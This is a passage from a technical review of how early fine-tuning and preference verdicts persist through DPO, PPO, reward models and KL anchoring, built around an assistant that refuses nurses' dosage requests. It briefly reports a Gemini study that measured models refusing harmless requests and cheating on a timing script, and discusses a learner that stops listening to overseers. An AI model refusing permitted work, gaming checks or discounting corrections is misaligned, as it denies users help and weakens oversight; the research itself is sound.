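Their example for DPO is immigration, using Llama-3-3B after training on WildChat. When the preferred answers supported immigration, the model's support rose by 0.53. When the preferred answers opposed it, the paper's text reports a change of 0.46 in *support*, which would mean that training against immigration had made the model favour it. The appendix shows that opposition, not support, rose by 0.46. Support fell by 0.06, and the rest of the increase in opposition came from the neutral share.

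The appendix also gives results for the other ten topics, and immigration isn't representative of them. On abortion, DPO raised opposition by 0.90, slightly more than it raised support in the other condition (0.84). On the death penalty, it raised opposition by 0.81. Opposition rose by more than 0.5 on five of the 11 topics, and an increase that large guarantees that opposition is now the most common stance. The paper's statement that the model doesn't adopt the opposed stance as its dominant one is therefore wrong for those five topics in this model.

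The next table averages the change towards the preferred stance over all 11 topics, calculated from the appendix.

| Model before preference training | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-3B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-3-4B after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-3-4B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
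| After Alpaca (model unclear) | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| After Alpaca (model unclear) | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Qwen's results fit the researchers' account of DPO, since its shift towards support was about twice as large as its shift towards opposition. Llama's results don't fit, because its average shift towards opposition was slightly larger. The account may hold for some combinations of model and topic, but on this evidence it doesn't hold for DPO in general.

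The last two rows are the paper's strongest evidence that the first stage doesn't fix a model's values. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition on every topic, by 0.16 to 0.54, and moved the model further than DPO did. PPO had barely moved the models fine-tuned on WildChat. However, all the drift magnitudes after Alpaca in the appendix are identical for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B, although the drift times differ. The models wouldn't match this closely by chance, so one set of figures is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which model these results belong to.

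If the figures are right for either model, the KL penalty can't fully explain why PPO preserved the WildChat stances, since the paper lists only one penalty strength for PPO. The answers a model already tends to write may matter more. A model that nearly always declines to take sides will seldom write an opposing answer for PPO to reward, while a model that gives opinions freely may write enough of them for training to push it in one direction. An assistant that nearly always refuses to tell nurses a dose has the same problem, and the remedy there would be to supply some answers that give the dose.

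### What could produce the uneven effect of DPO

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the pattern they see in DPO to a gradient that is strongest when the fine-tuned model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. The loss doesn't obviously work this way. At the start of training the model is identical to its reference, so every pair gets the same weight whatever stance the model favours.

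Training that shifts the log odds of two stances equally would still have unequal effects on their probabilities. Suppose training multiplies the odds of the preferred stance by 20. A stance that began at 40% ends at 93%, but one that began at 2% ends at only 29%. Someone who looked only at the percentages would conclude that DPO had amplified the first stance and only partly instilled the second, although the log odds rose by the same amount in both cases. The second stance ends lower because it started lower, and more training of the same kind should continue to narrow the gap unless the method has already reached its optimum.

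The paper's remark about β is harder to resolve. The researchers write that a *smaller* β keeps a DPO model closer to the reference and produces less drift. But in the closed-form solution a smaller β lets the model move further, and they describe its effect in PPO the same way. A smaller β does weaken each early step of DPO, so less drift in a short run is possible. The researchers tested several values, but the appendix's text doesn't give the direction of the effect, so it's unclear whether the sentence is a mistake or a finding.

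Another problem with the comparison between methods is that the researchers ran DPO with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but ran PPO and SimPO with a rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 20 times lower. They took these settings from earlier work, so the results are better evidence of what developers would get by following common practice than of how the algorithms themselves differ. SimPO moved the models much less than DPO did, even though it has no reference model to limit the change. The researchers suspected that the margin in SimPO's loss was the cause, but changing it made little difference. The lower learning rate is another obvious possible cause, but they don't report testing it.

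Drift times also don't directly compare the speed of the two stages, because each is a fraction of its own run and the runs had very different lengths. In the support condition, DPO had a drift time of 0.45 on immigration, five times that of fine-tuning on WildChat. But 45% of the short DPO run is about 400 steps of 32 pairs each, or 12,800 pairs including repeats, while the first WildChat copy had already trained on 64,000 conversations. Measured in examples, the later stage wasn't clearly slower. SimPO's drift time on immigration is 0.34 in the text but 1.00 in the appendix, and the appendix figure means the change was still under way near the end of the run.

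### Gemini with and without the later stages

These experiments used small models and public data, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds in a commercial assistant. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal research update from 2026, offers some evidence that it might. The company's interpretability team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's supervised data. They compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and any other later stages.

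The tests measured behavior as well as stated opinions. In one set, the team posed each dilemma in a single prompt and counted how often the model made the wrong choice. Other tests measured unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful. In a coding task, the model had to make a program run faster, as measured by a timing script it wasn't allowed to edit, and the team counted how often it cheated. They also ran automatic raters over responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. On all of these tests, the team found the fine-tuned models remarkably similar to the production ones, which they had not expected.

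The refusal tests come closest in this literature to the nurse's case at full scale. If Gemini already refuses harmless requests after supervised fine-tuning, a developer who wants fewer of these refusals should probably start with the fine-tuning examples. Google DeepMind draws a similar lesson and plans to intervene at that stage.

The team doesn't extend the claim to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also warn that many of the behaviours their automatic raters flagged in user conversations are probably false alarms. They attribute the effect to pretraining and fine-tuning together, which is a weaker claim than their title makes. A reader of the post asked how much of the effect was due to pretraining alone, but the comparison can't show this because it has no pretrained-only model.

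Other readers asked whether the data and settings exactly matched those used in production, and whether "SFT" included training on the answers of a model that had been given special instructions. The second question matters because training on another model's answers can pass on that model's traits. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* examines this problem. If an earlier Gemini that had been through reinforcement learning wrote some of the examples, then that earlier reinforcement learning may have shaped the new model's values.

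One commenter proposed another explanation, that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety is weak. The post's evidence can't rule this out, because a later stage of training would leave refusals unchanged, and the models equally similar, whether it couldn't change refusals or mostly rewarded other things, such as working code.

### How hard the default is to change

Neither study isolates the effect of a training stage coming first. In *Value Drifts*, the first stage differed from the second in method, data, learning rate and number of examples. Huang and colleagues came closer by using supervised fine-tuning in both stages. The quick reversals they found are evidence against the idea that a first round of examples permanently fixes a model's behaviour.

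Later training can also change refusals substantially when nobody intends it to, as Lu and colleagues found with both DPO and reinforcement learning on data that didn't target safety. Their models had learned to refuse during supervised fine-tuning, as Gemini presumably did, but that didn't prevent later training from changing this behaviour. The refusals may have changed partly because the models were small.

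There is good evidence that early examples set a model's default behavior, and fairly good evidence that later feedback doesn't change that default when the feedback is weak or concerns something else. A provisional judgment could therefore persist without anyone deciding to keep it. For example, a developer could write a few thousand refusals in the first month, move on to comparisons about tone and clarity, and find the refusals intact years later. But DPO on fewer than 10,000 pointed comparisons turned a mostly neutral model into one that opposed abortion in at least 90% of its answers.

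*Value Drifts* can't show how much harder the earlier training made this change, because it has no matched control that skipped the disputed topics. Without training such a control, the developer in the nurse example can still count how many of the second year's pairs compare a refusal with an answer that gives a dose. If there are only 50, it makes sense to collect more before blaming the first year's examples.

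## Whether early feedback decides how later feedback is read

A developer can collect many comparisons about the nurse's request and still fail to change the assistant if, during training, it interprets them differently from how the overseer meant them. This could happen if the assistant interprets each new verdict based on what it has already learned about the overseer. The first few verdicts would then affect how it interprets all the later ones, even if the overseer was least sure of those first few.

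### The argument

The argument comes from a discussion under Abram Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a 2020 blog post on AI alignment. Demski proposed a system that would get better at interpreting feedback as it trains, for example by taking account of comments in ordinary language as well as explicit ratings. People supply the first rule for scoring candidate question-answering systems. A *quantilizer* then picks some candidates by sampling from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted pool, instead of always taking the top one. The chosen candidates supply the scoring rule for the next round, and the process repeats.

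A reviewer who was summarizing the post for the Alignment Newsletter (presumably Rohin Shah, who ran it) objected that the first few pieces of feedback would determine how the system interpreted all the rest. If they were wrong, they might lock in a policy of ignoring future feedback. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The learner interprets new feedback using what it learned from earlier feedback.
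2. Some of what it learned earlier may be wrong.
3. A wrong interpretation can make the learner discount the very feedback that would correct it.
4. So it is especially important that the first feedback is right.

Demski had raised much the same worry in the post. He wrote that a partly trained system could easily stop listening to people on important matters where it was sure they were mistaken.

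How bad this is depends on how heavily the learner discounts votes against its current view. Suppose a vote that fits that view doubles its odds, while a vote against it shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Three votes for refusing the nurse, followed by three for answering, leave the learner about 70% confident in refusing. In the opposite order, it ends up about 70% confident in answering. In the first case, a sixth vote for answering would make the learner favor answering, so the early votes only delay the change. Their effect is permanent only if the learner ignores opposing votes completely.

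The first premise is true of Demski's proposal by design, but it is less clearly true of ordinary preference training. The Bradley-Terry formula is fixed in advance, so a vote for giving the dose always counts in favour of giving the dose, whatever the model learned earlier. In defence of simple methods, the reviewer made the related point that a crude, fixed rule for interpreting feedback during training can still produce a model that interprets people's instructions with care. If early verdicts affect how later ones are read in today's systems, they must do so less directly, through the models that score answers or the answers that raters see.

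### Starting again with all the feedback

Demski replied that a developer could in principle restart training after every interaction, so that each piece of feedback got equal treatment. He added that "in practice that would be intractable" and called it an ideal to approximate. A developer could also teach the system to approximate it, but that lesson would have to come early, so he granted the reviewer's point.

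The reviewer then posed a dilemma. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock in a bad outcome. If the order doesn't matter, the system can't consistently improve its interpretation over time.

Demski's answer was a procedure that does both:

1. Apply the simple starting rule to all the feedback collected so far, which gives a first set of systems.
2. Use those systems to interpret all the same feedback again, and select a better set.
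3. Repeat until the interpretation stops changing, or until going further looks unsafe.
4. Let people interact with the result and give more feedback, then go back to the first step with everything in the pool.

The reviewer still thought that the first few pieces of feedback would determine the first set of systems. Demski agreed that this was true of the system in his post, but said it was not true of one that restarts, where all the feedback so far determines the first set. He repeated that he was claiming only that order independence is compatible with using the best available interpretation, not that constant restarts were feasible. The reviewer still didn't follow his argument when the discussion ended.

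Demski seems right. The passes happen in order, but each one covers all the data, so it makes no difference which votes arrived first. In the nurse example, the first pass would include both years' votes. That pass could still produce a bad interpretation that later passes build on, but the cause would be the starting rule or the overall mix of feedback.

However, the reply assumes a fixed pool of feedback, whereas in the fourth step people respond to whatever the current system does. If early versions always refuse nurses, people may comment on the tone of the refusals and never get to judge an answer that gives a dose. Restarting stops the order of feedback in a fixed pool from mattering, but early training can still influence what goes into the pool. If developers restart only once per round of post-training, order effects also remain within each round.

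### What Demski asks of a learner

The proposal was an attempt to meet a list of demands from Demski's earlier post, *Learning Normativity* (2020). He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people express with the word "should". His main example is a child learning a language from adults who make mistakes and can't state all the rules. Four of the demands are relevant to provisional judgments.

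*No perfect feedback* means that any piece of feedback might be wrong, so the learner shouldn't treat any of it as certain. *Uncertain feedback* means that people can give feedback they aren't fully confident in, and the learner can still learn a lot from it. Soft labels partly allow this.

*Reinterpretable feedback* also requires that the learner be able to change its view of what an old verdict meant. Demski's examples include discovering that someone's feedback is worse just before lunch, and that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". In the nurse example, a vote for the refusal might have meant that strangers shouldn't get doses, or only that the other answer was careless about units. A soft label of 0.6 can't distinguish these meanings, even if it accurately records how the votes split.

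*Learning at all levels* concerns the rule for interpreting feedback. The developer can write that rule by hand or have the system learn it, but learning it requires another rule, which presents the same choice. Demski doesn't expect anyone to get a rule exactly right at any level, so he wants the system to accept feedback at every level and to carry lessons from one level to another. He judged that his first design couldn't reinterpret feedback, because it turned each piece into a permanent update.

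In the later post, Demski split reinterpretation into two demands and acknowledged that they conflict. *Robust listening* means the system never reaches a state where it entirely ignores people. *Arbitrary reinterpretation* means it may completely revise its view of what they meant. A learner that is free to reinterpret all feedback can explain away a correction, but if it can't reinterpret any, it will repeat the raters' mistakes. As a compromise, Demski has the simple rule take all feedback literally at the first stage and allows cleverer readings afterwards.

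The reviewer doubted that developers need anything this ambitious, and preferred a setting where they can notice that a method has failed, fix it and carry on. That goal is more practical, but it depends on lock-in staying low enough for the fix to take effect.

### Two ways to take uncertain evidence

*Learning Normativity* mentions two ways for a learner to take in evidence it doesn't fully trust. A *Jeffrey update* specifies the learner's new probability. *Virtual evidence* specifies only how strongly the evidence favours one side, as a factor that multiplies the odds.

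Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 that the overseer would, on reflection, want the nurse to get her dose. One report favours answering and another favours refusing. If the learner treats them as Jeffrey updates, it sets the probability to 0.8 on the report that favours answering and to 0.4 on the one that favours refusing. If it treats them as virtual evidence, it multiplies the odds by 4 and by 2/3 respectively, the factors that would move a learner from 0.5 to 0.8 and to 0.4.

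| Method | Report for answering first | Report for refusing first |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey updates | 0.5 → 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.4 → 0.8 |
| Virtual evidence | 0.5 → 0.8 → 0.73 | 0.5 → 0.4 → 0.73 |

With Jeffrey updates, the last report determines the final probability. Virtual evidence gives final odds of 1 × 4 × 2/3 = 8/3 in either order, a probability of 8/11, or about 0.73.

This alone does not show that the first method is irrational. According to Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Rudolf Carnap pointed out to Jeffrey in the late 1950s that a newly stated probability reflects all the evidence so far, old and new. Moving from 0.5 to 0.4 multiplies the odds by 2/3, but moving from 0.8 to 0.4 multiplies them by 1/6. The two reports of "0.4" therefore reflect different amounts of new evidence, and there is no reason they should have the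 same effect.

If an overseer revises a provisional judgment by going over last year's reasons again, and now puts the probability at 0.4, her new figure should replace the old one, because multiplying the two would count last year's reasons twice. But if the second year's raters know nothing about the first year's votes, their votes are separate evidence, and the learner should combine both years' votes. The developer can't tell which case applies from a count of 60 votes to 40 alone.

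Order can matter even when the two reports answer different questions. In an example from Wagner's paper, the learner starts at 30% on one question and 50% on a related one. Setting the first question to 50% and then the second to 50% leaves the first at 48.9%. In the reverse order, the first question ends at 50% and the second at 45.2%. Wagner shows that the order does not matter if each update instead fixes the ratio of new odds to old odds.

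The ideal forms of two training methods fit this scheme quite well. Preference optimization with last year's assistant as the reference multiplies the existing odds, so it acts like virtual evidence. This is why the second year's votes exactly cancelled the first year's in the nurse example. Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and answers, run until the model matches the mixture, acts like a Jeffrey update, because the newest mixture sets the odds regardless of what they were before.

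### Why gradient training guarantees neither

Real training follows gradients for a limited number of steps, and each gradient depends on the weights at that moment. Let $A$ and $B$ be the losses on two pieces of feedback, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ the matrices of second derivatives. Taking a step on $A$ and then one on $B$ moves the weights $\theta$ to approximately

$$\theta - \eta\nabla A - \eta\nabla B + \eta^2 H_B \nabla A.$$

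In the opposite order, the last term is $\eta^2 H_A \nabla B$. The two results therefore differ by about

$$\eta^2\,(H_B \nabla A - H_A \nabla B),$$

which is usually not zero. It is tiny for a single small step, but it can add up over thousands of steps on one kind of feedback followed by thousands on another.

A model with one adjustable number shows the effect. Let $z$ be the log odds of giving the dose and $p$ the probability. With a learning rate of 1, a supervised step on the answer raises $z$ by $1-p$, and a step on the refusal lowers it by $p$. If the model starts at 50%, a step on the answer followed by one on the refusal leaves it giving the dose 46.9% of the time, and the opposite order leaves it at 53.1%.

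Here the later example has more influence, the reverse of what the argument predicts. The quick reversals that Huang and colleagues found in supervised fine-tuning also suggest that later training has more influence. In a large network, early training could instead change the internal features that later training builds on, and the formula doesn't rule out an advantage for the early examples. It shows only that gradient descent doesn't make order irrelevant. Shuffling all the feedback into a single run removes any systematic advantage for the older feedback, which makes Demski's restart attractive even if it can only be approximate.

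### When order doesn't matter and the learner is still wrong

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski notes that a Bayesian learner can manage without a perfectly trusted source of feedback, but only if it has the right prior (the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence).

Suppose raters split 60 to 40 in favour of answering the nurse, and a learner considers two explanations. In one, the overseer wants the dose given and the raters report this faithfully. In the other, the overseer wants a refusal, but 60% of raters favour the answer because helpful text is pleasant to read. The learner starts with a probability of 10% for the first explanation and 90% for the second. Both explanations predict exactly the same votes, so these probabilities will be unchanged after a million votes, in any order.

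This learner never discards a vote, but no number of votes can change its view of the overseer. That would take a different kind of evidence, such as the raters' reasons. If the learner's prior also makes it distrust stated reasons, the same problem arises one level up, which is roughly why Demski wants learning at all levels. An early verdict could produce such a prior, but so could pretraining text or a careless choice by the developer.

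### Reward models that outlive their labels

In ordinary RLHF, early judgments persist most obviously through the reward model. A reward model fitted to last year's labels keeps scoring new answers by the standard those labels reflect.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied what to carry over from one round of feedback to the next. In each of four rounds, an assistant with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the pairs in place of a human rater. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those labels and optimized the assistant against it. They then scored the assistant with the large model, which represented what people really wanted.

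The small reward model worked best when trained on the comparisons from every round, rather than on only the newest comparisons or on a sample from all rounds that kept the dataset the same size. Averaging the scores of successive reward models did no better than using the latest one alone. With larger reward models, however, averaging came close to training on every round's comparisons by the fourth round.

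However, the simulated rater's preferences never changed, so the old labels were still correct and pooling provided more good data. When the overseer does change her mind, pooling mixes her old verdict with her new one. In the nurse example, the two years of votes total 100 for each response, so the reward gap is zero and the assistant refuses 50% of the time at any β. Averaging last year's reward model with this year's gives the same result. Using only the new labels would recover the new verdict, and relabelling the old ones might also keep the benefits of pooling.

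Wolf and colleagues also compared ways to start the assistant in each round. With the sampled comparisons, assistants that restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model improved every time. Those that continued from the previous round failed to recover after exploiting flaws in the reward model, and their average score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. The researchers attribute the failure to recover to a loss of variety in the assistant's answers. Because they trained every new reward model from the same initial checkpoint, this failure is good evidence that early optimization can do lasting damage to an assistant, but it is little evidence of whether anything misread the later labels.

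A developer who replaces the assistant but keeps the old reward model would train the new assistant on the overseer's earlier judgments, and the reward model may also fit the new assistant badly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a finding by Abramson and colleagues that a reward model trained alongside one assistant may not work for a completely new one.

### AI judges

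Developers can also have a language model judge which of two responses is better. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) notes that training a reward model on these labels is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's judgments. If the judge learned an early verdict in its own training, the reward model can learn it too, and by then people may have forgotten that the original vote was close.

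Suppose the developer uses last year's assistant as the judge, and its soft labels give refusals a 98.3% chance of being preferred, matching how often it refuses. A new model trained on these labels with β = 1 would also refuse 98.3% of the time. Training on the raters' own labels with the same β would have preserved their original split.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* describes a separate problem in which a reward model becomes "stale" as the assistant's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on. The paper's simpler alternative is to have a language model judge score each new answer directly during training. This removes the stale reward model but not the judge's own tendencies. A developer can revise the judge's written instructions in an afternoon, though, so the judge might be the easiest of the carriers to fix.

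The paper doesn't test whether a judge passes on a verdict that its overseer has dropped. Researchers could test this directly by training two judges that differ only in the early verdict, giving both the revised guidelines, and comparing their labels on requests from nurses, carers and students. Any remaining difference would come from the early verdict.

### What the raters get to see

Raters usually compare answers that the current model has written. If the assistant gives the dose half the time, about 500 of every 1,000 random pairs will pair a refusal with an answer that gives the dose. If it refuses 98.3% of the time, only about 34 will. Nearly all the rest will pair two refusals, with no value gap between them.

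Fresh comparisons do have advantages. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes repeatedly collecting comparisons on newer models, adding them to the existing data, and training new reward models and assistants on the mixture. To check that the gains didn't just come from more data, the researchers compared two runs with about the same amount of data. One used about 44,000 of the original comparisons. The other used 15,000 of these, 15,000 involving answers picked by rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the one that scores highest), and 15,000 from the newer models. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

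This shows that the source of the compared answers matters even when the amount of data stays the same. The experiment differs from the nurse's problem, though, because it tested general quality and nobody had reversed a judgment. Newer models probably gave raters better answers to choose between, whereas a model that nearly always refuses gives them hardly any choice on the disputed point.

Raters' standards may narrow as the answers they see become less varied. Szymanski and colleagues suspected that people's criteria reflect the outputs they are shown. If so, raters who see only refusals might come to judge assistants mainly on how well they refuse.

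The developer can avoid much of this by deliberately making some of the pairs compare the assistant's refusal with an answer from the base model or one written by a pharmacist. It should do this before restarting on the pooled feedback, because restarting won't add the missing comparisons.

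## Anchoring a model to a reference, and what the anchor preserves

Even well-chosen comparisons can move the assistant only as far as the KL penalty allows. *Anchoring* means keeping a model close to a reference, in its answer probabilities or in its weights. According to work reviewed in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a model trained by DPO without an anchor can give some answers extreme probabilities and degenerate badly. But the penalty applies equally to behaviour worth keeping and to verdicts the overseer has since dropped, so its effect depends on which reference the developer picks.

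### What two rounds add up to

Suppose the developer uses the latest assistant as the reference each time it trains on new feedback. The closed-form optimum from the single-round case still applies, because it holds for any reference that gives every possible answer some probability, as Zhang (2026) sets out in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. Write $\pi_0$ for the base model, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards in the two years. The first round gives

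$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r_1(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The second round multiplies that model's probabilities by the exponential of the new reward:

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r_2(x,y)/\beta} \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y))/\beta}.$$

The first round's normalizing constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out. After more rounds, the exponent contains the sum of all the rewards, weighted equally from oldest to newest. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning more generally, where repeated KL penalties lead to a uniform average over past value estimates.

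This is why the second year's votes only brought the assistant back to 50% in the nurse example. To reverse the first verdict fully, they would have to cancel it and then add as much again. At any β, that takes a gap of 0.811, or odds of 2.25 to 1, so about 69 of 100 raters would have to favour answering.

Training a model on the same feedback twice makes it follow the raters' verdict more often, even though the raters are no surer than before. Two rounds have the same optimum as one round with half the β, so at β = 0.1 a second vote of 60 to 40 for refusing would raise the refusal rate from 98.3% to 99.97%. After five such rounds, 88 of 100 raters would have to favour answering for a single round to bring the refusal rate back to 50%.

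The derivation assumes that each round reaches its exact optimum and that β stays fixed. If the first round stopped early, the second would have less to cancel, and it would cancel less if it stopped early itself. If β changes, the exponent becomes $r_1/\beta_1 + r_2/\beta_2$, so halving β in the second year doubles the weight of the second verdict, and a vote of 60 to 40 is then enough for a full reversal.

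The rewards must also not depend on the current model. Some methods replace the reward with the *advantage*, which is how much an answer's reward exceeds the current model's average. That does no harm here, since subtracting the same average from both responses' rewards leaves the gap between them unchanged. A more serious problem is that the first round could make $r_2$ wrong if it leaves raters seeing almost nothing but refusals.

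A developer may end up with a moving reference for reasons unrelated to the overseer's judgments. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes an algorithm that replaces the original model with the previous round's model as the reference so that it can use freshly generated answers. Zhang's method uses the recent copy of the model that wrote the training answers as its reference, because large systems generate answers with slightly outdated copies. Rewards can therefore accumulate many times within a single run, and the penalty limits the size of each step but not how far the model moves in total.

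### What a fixed reference protects

If the developer uses the base model as the reference in both years, the second year's optimum is the same as if the first year had never happened. This holds even if training starts from last year's weights, because the starting point and the reference are separate choices. The result concerns only the optimum, and training may still take longer to reach it from last year's weights.

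But anchoring to the base model preserves none of the overseer's judgments. Last year's training may also have taught the assistant to refuse requests for poisons, and the developer would have to include that lesson in the data again every year. A base model is also a poor assistant, so developers usually use the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, which preserves the judgments in the example answers.

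Suppose those examples taught the model to refuse nurses 90% of the time, and 60 of 100 raters now favour answering. The assistant would still refuse 86% of the time with β = 1, but only 13.5% with β = 0.1. A strong anchor to the fine-tuned model can therefore outweigh a clear majority of raters, which fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation of why PPO left most stances where fine-tuning had put them.

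The penalty compares the two models prompt by prompt, so a developer could in principle use different references for different questions. It could use last year's assistant for requests about poisons and the base model for the nurse's request. The developer would need to keep a list of unsettled questions and run both reference models during training. It would also have to decide how to handle borderline requests, such as the pharmacy student's.

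*LAPO* (2026) argues that KL penalties draw a model towards its reference's limitations. It proposes instead averaging the raw next-token scores of the reference and the trained model, with a fixed or adjustable weight, and generating training answers from the mixture. But the reference still influences those answers. If the reference is last year's assistant, with half the weight, and it refuses at odds of 58 to 1, the trained model must favour answering by 58 to 1 for the mixture to answer half the time.

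### References that follow the model

A compromise is to let the reference trail behind the model as it trains. An *exponential moving average* does this by mixing a small share $\mu$ of the current weights $\theta$ into the average at each update:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + \mu\,\theta.$$

With μ = 0.01, the initial contents make up only half of the average after 69 updates. This kind of reference protects recent behaviour, and it protects the starting point less as training continues.

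In an idealized version of the nurse example, averaging weights has the same effect as averaging log odds, and the model is always at its optimum relative to the average. The second year begins with an average that refuses 60% of the time, so with β = 1 the model's first optimum is giving the dose 50% of the time. The model then stays 0.405 ahead of the average in log odds, and each update moves the average by 1% of that distance. The model gives the dose 60% of the time after 100 updates, 69% after 200, and 98.3% after 1,000. One round with a fixed reference and β = 0.1 also reaches 98.3%.

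The old verdict therefore can't limit the new one indefinitely. But the same process would also have made the first year's tentative refusal firmer, and it has no stopping point before certainty, so the result now depends as much on the length of the run as on β.

A formula from Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, leads to the same conclusion for weights. They show that if the pull of the reward stays constant, the distance between the model and its average settles at a fixed value. It follows that both keep moving. In a direction of weight space where the KL penalty has curvature $\lambda$, the speed is a fraction

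$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \eta\beta\lambda}$$

of what it would be without a penalty, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With μ = 0.01 and ηβλ = 0.04, the model moves at a fifth of the speed. A fixed reference corresponds to μ = 0, and the model eventually stops.

Zhang and Ba tested a moving-average reference with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 31.2% with a fixed reference and 34.8% with a moving one. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, the moving reference improved results on all six test sets. They found that fully fine-tuned models still needed a small KL penalty to prevent training from collapsing. The gains are evidence that a looser anchor helps a model learn. They don't show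 how the model responds when a verdict is reversed, because these tasks have checkable answers that never change.

Developers can use moving references with DPO as well. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) describe trust-region DPO, which either blends the current model into the reference at every step or replaces the reference with the current model at regular intervals. They argue that the DPO loss flattens as a model moves away from its reference. If the probability of good answers has begun to fall by then, the fall may be hard to reverse with further training. Updating the reference restores the loss's curvature.

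They first fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on conversations and then trained it on preference pairs. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, was 18.2% with ordinary DPO, 27.3% with blending and 27.7% with periodic replacement. The advantage was less consistent on a dialogue dataset, where a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with blending won 42.4% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 32.4%, but a 6.9-billion-parameter one won 35.0% and lost 40.6%.

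In the Llama experiments, the blended reference took 80% of its weights from the current model at each step, so after five steps 0.03% of the original reference was left. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that their best models end up further from the fine-tuned model than models trained with ordinary DPO, and they don't regard this as a problem in itself. If the aim is better answers, they may be right. But an overseer who wants to keep a thin majority from becoming a firm policy loses the limit that a fixed reference would have provided.

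*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* also covers sDPO, a method that trains on one portion of the data at a time and updates the reference between portions. If the developer split a large set of nurse comparisons into four portions, each with votes of 60 to 40 for refusing, and trained to the optimum on each with β = 1, the assistant would refuse 84% of the time. Training on all the votes at once would give a refusal rate of 60%.

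### Anchoring the weights

Some penalties act on the weights directly. *Elastic weight consolidation*, a method from research on continual learning, adds a cost for changing each weight $\theta_i$ from its old value:

$$\frac{c}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

The number $c$ sets the penalty's overall strength, and $F_i$ estimates how much the model's behaviour on the old data depends on that weight. The penalty helps preserve the behaviour represented in those data. If they include last year's nurse refusals, changing the weights that produce those refusals incurs an especially large penalty. The developer can leave out disputed examples when estimating $F_i$, but the nurse refusals probably share many weights with refusals that the overseer still wants.

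A simpler approach is to train freely and then average the weights from before and after. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared this with several other ways to keep a model from forgetting skills. Their main tests used OpenLLaMA-3B and covered common-sense question answering, reading comprehension and translation. For a given reward, averaging preserved these skills better than nearly all the alternatives, including plain penalties on weight changes, low-rank updates and early stopping. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much replayed text as feedback data.

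Lin and colleagues were trying to preserve skills that everyone agreed were worth keeping. Averaging a model with last year's assistant would bring back some of the assistant's refusals along with some of its skill at translation. Lin and colleagues got better trade-offs by averaging different layers in different proportions, but someone would have to test whether any layers carry the refusals without the skills.

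Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) combine several kinds of averaging in *WARP*. They train several copies of a model separately, each with a moving average of its own weights as the reference. They then merge the copies and interpolate the result back towards the starting model. The merged model can be the starting point for another round. They report higher reward on Google's Gemma 7B at the same KL distance from the fine-tuned model, but each round requires several reinforcement learning runs. When Zhang and Ba tried WARP on their search task, it reached 10.6% accuracy, against 31.2% for GRPO with a fixed reference. They attribute the gap to WARP penalizing whole answers instead of each token.

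The interpolation can weaken old verdicts, which matters for an overseer who changes her mind. Suppose the developer uses last year's assistant as the reference but moves the finished weights halfway back to the original model at the end of every year. If this halves the log odds, the first verdict has half the weight of the second by the end of the second year. With β = 0.1, the assistant then gives the dose 73% of the time, compared with 50% without the interpolation. Each further year halves the old verdict's weight again. If the developer repeats a verdict every year, its effect levels off at the strength of a single full round instead of growing without limit.

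This works only if the interpolation is towards the original model. Between rounds, WARP interpolates towards the model that the latest round started from, which weakens the new judgment and leaves the earlier ones at full strength.

### Models that have had too much fine-tuning

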